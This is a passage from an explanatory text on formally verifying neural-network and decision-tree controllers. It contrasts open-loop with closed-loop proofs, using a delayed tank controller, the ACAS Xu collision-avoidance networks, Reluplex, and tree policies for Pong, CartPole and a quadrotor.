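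The refutation does not yet help anyone check a controller in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never outperform the solvers already in use.

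The algorithm also does not extend to every NP problem. Translating subset sum into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The same would probably happen with a network, because writing its arithmetic as logical conditions takes extra variables for the digits of every sum.

### What network verifiers can handle

Hardness results describe the worst case, and practical tools often do much better. A network verifier takes a range of inputs and a condition on the output, then tries to prove that the condition always holds or to find a counterexample. Checking a sufficient reason is a problem of this kind, with some inputs fixed and the others free to vary.

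Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the three-unit valve controller never chooses a setting above 3.5 when the temperature x is between 5 and 6 and the pressure y is between 2 and 3. The verifier first calculates the range of the sum inside each unit:

- x − y − 1 is between 1 and 3.
- x + 2y − 6 is between 3 and 6.
- 4 − x is between −2 and −1.

Combining the three ranges separately gives a maximum setting of 2 × 3 − 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, which is too high to prove the claim. But the ranges also show that the units for the first two sums are always active and the unit for the last one never is. The setting is therefore always x − 4y + 5, and its maximum is 6 − 8 + 5 = 3. This proves the claim for every temperature and pressure in the range.

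If a unit's input sum could be either positive or negative, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. The number of cases can double with every unit, but good estimates of the sums' ranges make most splits unnecessary.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest between 13 such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines this kind of range calculation with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor. Each tool had at most six hours for each set of problems, with a limit of 100 seconds per question for some image networks.

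Several of the problems concerned control, such as checking whether a network keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable, or whether a network's predicted power-grid settings stay close enough to the limits on voltage, generation and power flow. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, more than a million times as many as the 97-parameter controller with 16 units.

The tools may not be able to answer every question about a network in the problem sets. They get no points when they run out of time, and some of the sets deliberately leave out questions that simple methods can answer. Questions about image networks usually cover only small changes to one picture, whereas an engineer may need a guarantee for a controller's whole operating range. Still, compact controllers with few inputs are much smaller than the largest networks these tools can attempt.

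A verifier can answer more than one of the four questions. An engineer can shorten a sufficient reason for a network's decision the same way as for a tree, by dropping inputs one at a time, with one call to the verifier per input. Finding the shortest reason can take exponentially many calls, but with four inputs there are only 16 sets to try. Finding out which sensors a network uses requires comparing two runs of it. The contest's original question format could not express such comparisons, but a version released in 2026 allows questions about several networks at once.

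An operator can confirm a counterexample by running the controller on it, but usually has to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. To discourage false answers, the contest deducts 150 points for each one and awards 10 for each correct answer.

Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while computers round the result of each calculation. A network whose output is very close to a limit may therefore pass on one machine and fail on another. Ladner and colleagues made the contest's results reproducible by fixing the software that runs the networks, but they acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation. An engineer can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs. A tree that tests one variable at a time mostly avoids the problem, because it compares readings directly with thresholds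 and has no long sums in which rounding errors could build up.

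## What does reading the model leave out when it runs a system over time?

A verifier can prove that a valve controller never chooses a setting above 3.5, but this does not prove that the tank never overflows. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the readings it receives next. Engineers call a statement about a single output an *open-loop* property. A *closed-loop* property concerns the controller and the controlled system running together. Proving a closed-loop property therefore also requires a description of how the system responds.

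### Two sensible rules and a long pipe

Suppose a controller reads the water level in a tank once a minute and follows two rules:

- If the level is below 50 cm, pump water in.
- If the level is 50 cm or higher, pump water out.

A controller raises or lowers the level in a tank by 3 cm with each command. It can be written as a tree with one test and two leaves, or as a network with the single unit max(0, 50 − level), where the pump fills the tank whenever the output is positive. Both versions take seconds to read, and neither looks wrong.

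If every command takes effect at once, a tank that starts at 49 cm alternates between 49 and 52 cm, which is harmless. But suppose the water travels through a long pipe and every command takes effect two minutes late. If the level is 49 cm and rising, the readings are then

49, 52, 55, 58, 55, 52, 49, 46, 43, 46, 49,

and the cycle repeats. The controller starts draining the tank as soon as the level passes 50 cm, but two earlier fill commands have yet to take effect. If the tank is 57 cm deep, it overflows every ten minutes.

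The delay caused by the pipe doesn't appear in the tree or the network, so each looks the same whether the pipe is short or long. An experienced engineer might suspect the problem, but only if they knew about the pipe.

One remedy is to leave the pump off while the level is between 45 and 55 cm. The level then settles, because only two more changes of 3 cm arrive after it enters this band. But with a delay of four minutes, even this controller can make the level swing between 41 and 59 cm.

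### A table of 600 million scores

The best-studied example of this problem is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS consists of many if-then rules. The rules are readable, but Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that changing any of them can affect the risk of collision and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict, so even small changes require extensive analysis.

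The successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of scores. Engineers divide the possible encounters into a grid of states and give a computer a model of how aircraft move, including random manoeuvres and slow pilots. Collisions carry a large penalty and alerts a small one. The computer then works backwards from the moment of collision to calculate

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

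Q(s, a) is the score for giving advisory a in state s, and R is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. P is the probability that s′ is the next state. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the advisories available in s′. Each score therefore includes a prediction, based on the aircraft model, of what will happen later.

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes its table for turns. A state consists of the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table has 120 million states, each with five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one for each weak or strong turn to the left or right. These 600 million numbers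 take up over 2 GB, even after engineers shrank the table by a factor of 180. For older aircraft computers, the table would have to be below about 120 MB.

Julian and colleagues tried decision trees first. Trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, while a 2.4 MB network did so in 2.02%. If each stored number takes four bytes, a 100 MB tree has over five million nodes. Reading it at two minutes per leaf would take more than 40 years of full-time work.

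The single network was too slow, so the researchers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. They then simulated 10 million encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The rate was 1.451 per 10,000 encounters with the final networks and 1.472 with the table.

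### What Reluplex proved

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of 45 such networks. Each had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, for a total of 13,305 weights and constants. They considered it impossible to reason through networks of this size by hand.

Checking every combination of active and inactive units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. The Reluplex verifier instead treats the sum entering a unit and the unit's output as separate variables. It temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time as it looks for a violation. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only if repeated repairs fail. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

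The researchers tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. For example, they proved for 42 networks that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Of the 171 checks, 130 proved the property, 36 found a violation and five ran out of time. One property, tested on a single network, took about 50 hours to prove.

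In 35 of the 36 violations, "clear of conflict" got the worst score although the intruder was far away and much slower. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining violation was a real fault in which a network contradicted the table, and they planned to retrain that network. A person still has to decide whether each violation a verifier finds is an error in the network or in the property.

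All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they cover the network's output for a given input, not how the drone moves over time. Guy Katz and colleagues left to future work a proof that a drone following the advisories avoids collisions.

### Flying the networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that proof. One way to analyse a controller over time, which *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes, is to write a formula with a copy of the controller for every time step. An encounter of 159 seconds, with one advisory per second, would need 159 copies with 300 units each, or 47,700 units. Bak and Tran avoided this by working backwards from collisions:

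1. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those states to a grid and ran the networks on them, keeping only states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no states remained, which proved the group unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

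Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The collisions also occurred when the networks ran without rounding.

In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but very different numbers as inputs to the networks. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. An engineer could explain what every unit does without discovering either encounter, because the danger comes from a sequence of advisories and the drone's response to them.

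The result also depended on speed. Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounding was safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With the same networks but no rounding, they found a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

Random testing rarely reveals such encounters. On average, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing, or about one collision in 21 million simulations. Comparing overall collision rates can also hide the problem, because a system that prevents many collisions may still cause some.

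### Would the table have been easier to check?

A reader can look up any state in the table and see which advisory scores best and by how much. This is more informative than a tree leaf that holds only an action. But reading all 120 million states at two minutes each would take about 2,000 years, and the scores are hard to judge without the model that produced them.

Sydney Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified system that can advise a pilot to climb or descend. In some states just before a collision, it gives no advisory because neither manoeuvre could prevent the collision by then, and an alert would only add a penalty. A reader who knew nothing about how the aircraft move might take these entries for serious mistakes and change them, with no benefit.

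A computer could check an open-loop property of the table's stored states by scanning them, which is easier than running Reluplex on 45 networks. Closed-loop safety is harder to establish. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) puts the number of cases in the core ACAS X table at half a trillion or more, too many to verify directly. Researchers instead use equations of motion to derive a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of states where following that advisory keeps the aircraft safe. They can then check whether the system gives each advisory only in those states.

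The table's readable entries did not guarantee safety either. According to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), earlier research had shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is unclear whether the table would have caused the collisions they found.

Regulators have accepted ACAS X with its table, but not with the networks. Sydney Katz and colleagues write that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) propose combining the two kinds of model by running a network on every state in the table and storing the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In a simplified system for turns, the networks were right in 99.65% of states, and together with the stored exceptions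 they took only 4.76 MiB.

The combined system is guaranteed to match the table at every grid point, but it also keeps any unsafe advisory in the table. The simplified system also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. This restriction is significant because Bak and Tran proved their own system safe, with rounding, at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, but it was unsafe over the full range. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full standard would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in each part of their system.

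The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues included them in the 2026 verification contest, with 186 checks based on the original ten properties. A tool can therefore pass every check without showing that the networks prevent collisions.

### Tree policies in a closed loop

Bastani and colleagues developed their distillation method, VIPER, partly to produce policies that software can verify. They tested one of its trees on a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree had 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and played perfectly in 50 simulated games.

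They then combined the tree with the equations for the ball and paddle, and used a solver to check whether the paddle could ever miss. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and sometimes missed. An engineer could read all 16 leaves in about half an hour but would not see this oscillation in them because, like the one in the tank, it depends on how the system moves.

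The researchers found two ways to fix the fault. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the affected states. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9 and leave the tree unchanged. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and keeps a minimum vertical speed. The second fix shows that the same tree can be unsafe in one system and safe in another.

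For CartPole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect score. Using a linear approximation of the pole's motion, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up for the first ten steps. But a perfect score required only that the pole not fall. Neither the tree nor the original network met the stricter requirement of stability, which is that the pole come to rest upright.

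They therefore trained another three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. Proving it stable near the upright position took 3.9 seconds and used only the formula in the leaf that covers that position. A ReLU network is also linear within each of its regions, so a similar proof should be possible for some networks.

The direct comparison with Reluplex tested an open-loop property. Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for the Atari version of Pong, so they measured how far the game state could change without altering the policy's action. This took under 2.9 seconds per state for a 769-node tree. For a separately trained network, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four states and ran out of time after an hour on a fifth.

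This is strong evidence that trees of this size are easy to verify, but the researchers did not match the tree and the network for size. A tree with 7,967 nodes, made with an older method, took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so larger trees take longer. The researchers also trained a tree with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot but reported no proof about it.

### Between one action and the next

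Bastani and colleagues checked the game of Pong only at separate time steps. A real system keeps moving between them, so a drone could leave a safe corridor and return before the next check. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that covers the time in between.

To prove how a system controlled by a decision tree will behave over time, researchers start with a set of possible states and send it down the tree. If the set lies on both sides of a threshold, they split it. For each piece, they use the equations of motion to compute a region that contains every state the system could pass through before the next action. Then they repeat the process. If no new states appear after some step, the proof holds for unlimited time.

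Slides by Schilling and colleagues show a CartPole tree small enough to state in one sentence. It pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise pushes it right. The tree selects one of these two pushes every 0.02 seconds, so even when the pole is upright and still, it pushes the cart right, which tips the pole left. Whether the resulting oscillation stays small depends on gravity and the masses of the cart and pole, which do not appear in the tree. Using the equations of motion, the researchers proved that the pole stays within its limit indefinitely.

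They also verified a 177-node tree that copies a network for steering a quadrotor drone. The paper gives two different times for this, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. An earlier team verified the network itself but had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The teams used different software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a tree.

Verification time depended more on how often the set of possible states crossed a threshold than on the number of nodes, since each crossing can split the set. No split is needed if neighbouring leaves give the same action. Networks whose outputs change smoothly have an advantage here because similar states usually lead to similar actions, while a tree can switch actions abruptly at a threshold.

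In the worst case, a set could split at every step into as many pieces as the tree has leaves. A binary tree with 177 nodes has 89 leaves, so 30 steps could produce up to 89³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁵⁸, pieces.

Schilling and colleagues prove that other methods face this difficulty too. Without a time limit, the question of whether a tree-controlled system will reach its goal safely is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Both results hold even if each action changes the system in the same way regardless of its state, as in the tank without a delay. It can therefore be very hard to answer questions about a long sequence of a tree's decisions, even when it is easy to answer them about a single decision.

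*VESPA* (2026) uses trees in a similar way. It treats each leaf as a box of states, cuts the set of possible states along the edges of these boxes, and moves each piece forward with a function that describes the controlled system. The cuts are exact when the sets are boxes, which is an advantage of testing one variable at a time.

### What each proof relied on

The controller's form helped in most of these proofs, but every closed-loop proof also needed a description of the system:

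| Analysis | What helped in the controller's form | What came from the model of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, ten ACAS Xu properties | Each ReLU unit has only two linear cases | Nothing, since the properties were open-loop |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu encounters | Nothing, since they only ran the networks | Speeds, turn rates and the intruder's straight path |
| Bastani and colleagues, simplified Pong | Each leaf prescribes one action | Movement of the ball and paddle |
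| Bastani and colleagues, CartPole stability | One linear formula near the upright position | Approximate equations for the cart and pole |
| Schilling and colleagues, quadrotor | Each test compares one variable with a threshold | Equations of flight |

Bak and Tran's method would work as well for a tree as for a network, because it doesn't depend on the controller's internal structure. They point out that rounding the inputs makes a network behave like a large lookup table. Their method needs the number of rounded states to be manageable, which again favours controllers with few sensors.

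A closed-loop proof is only as reliable as its model of the environment. The collisions Bak and Tran found are serious because they occur even under ideal conditions. Their proof of safety at high speeds is less reassuring, since a real intruder may turn and a real drone may respond late. For the tank, a proof that assumes a two-minute delay no longer applies once someone installs a longer pipe, even though every rule and weight in the controller is unchanged.
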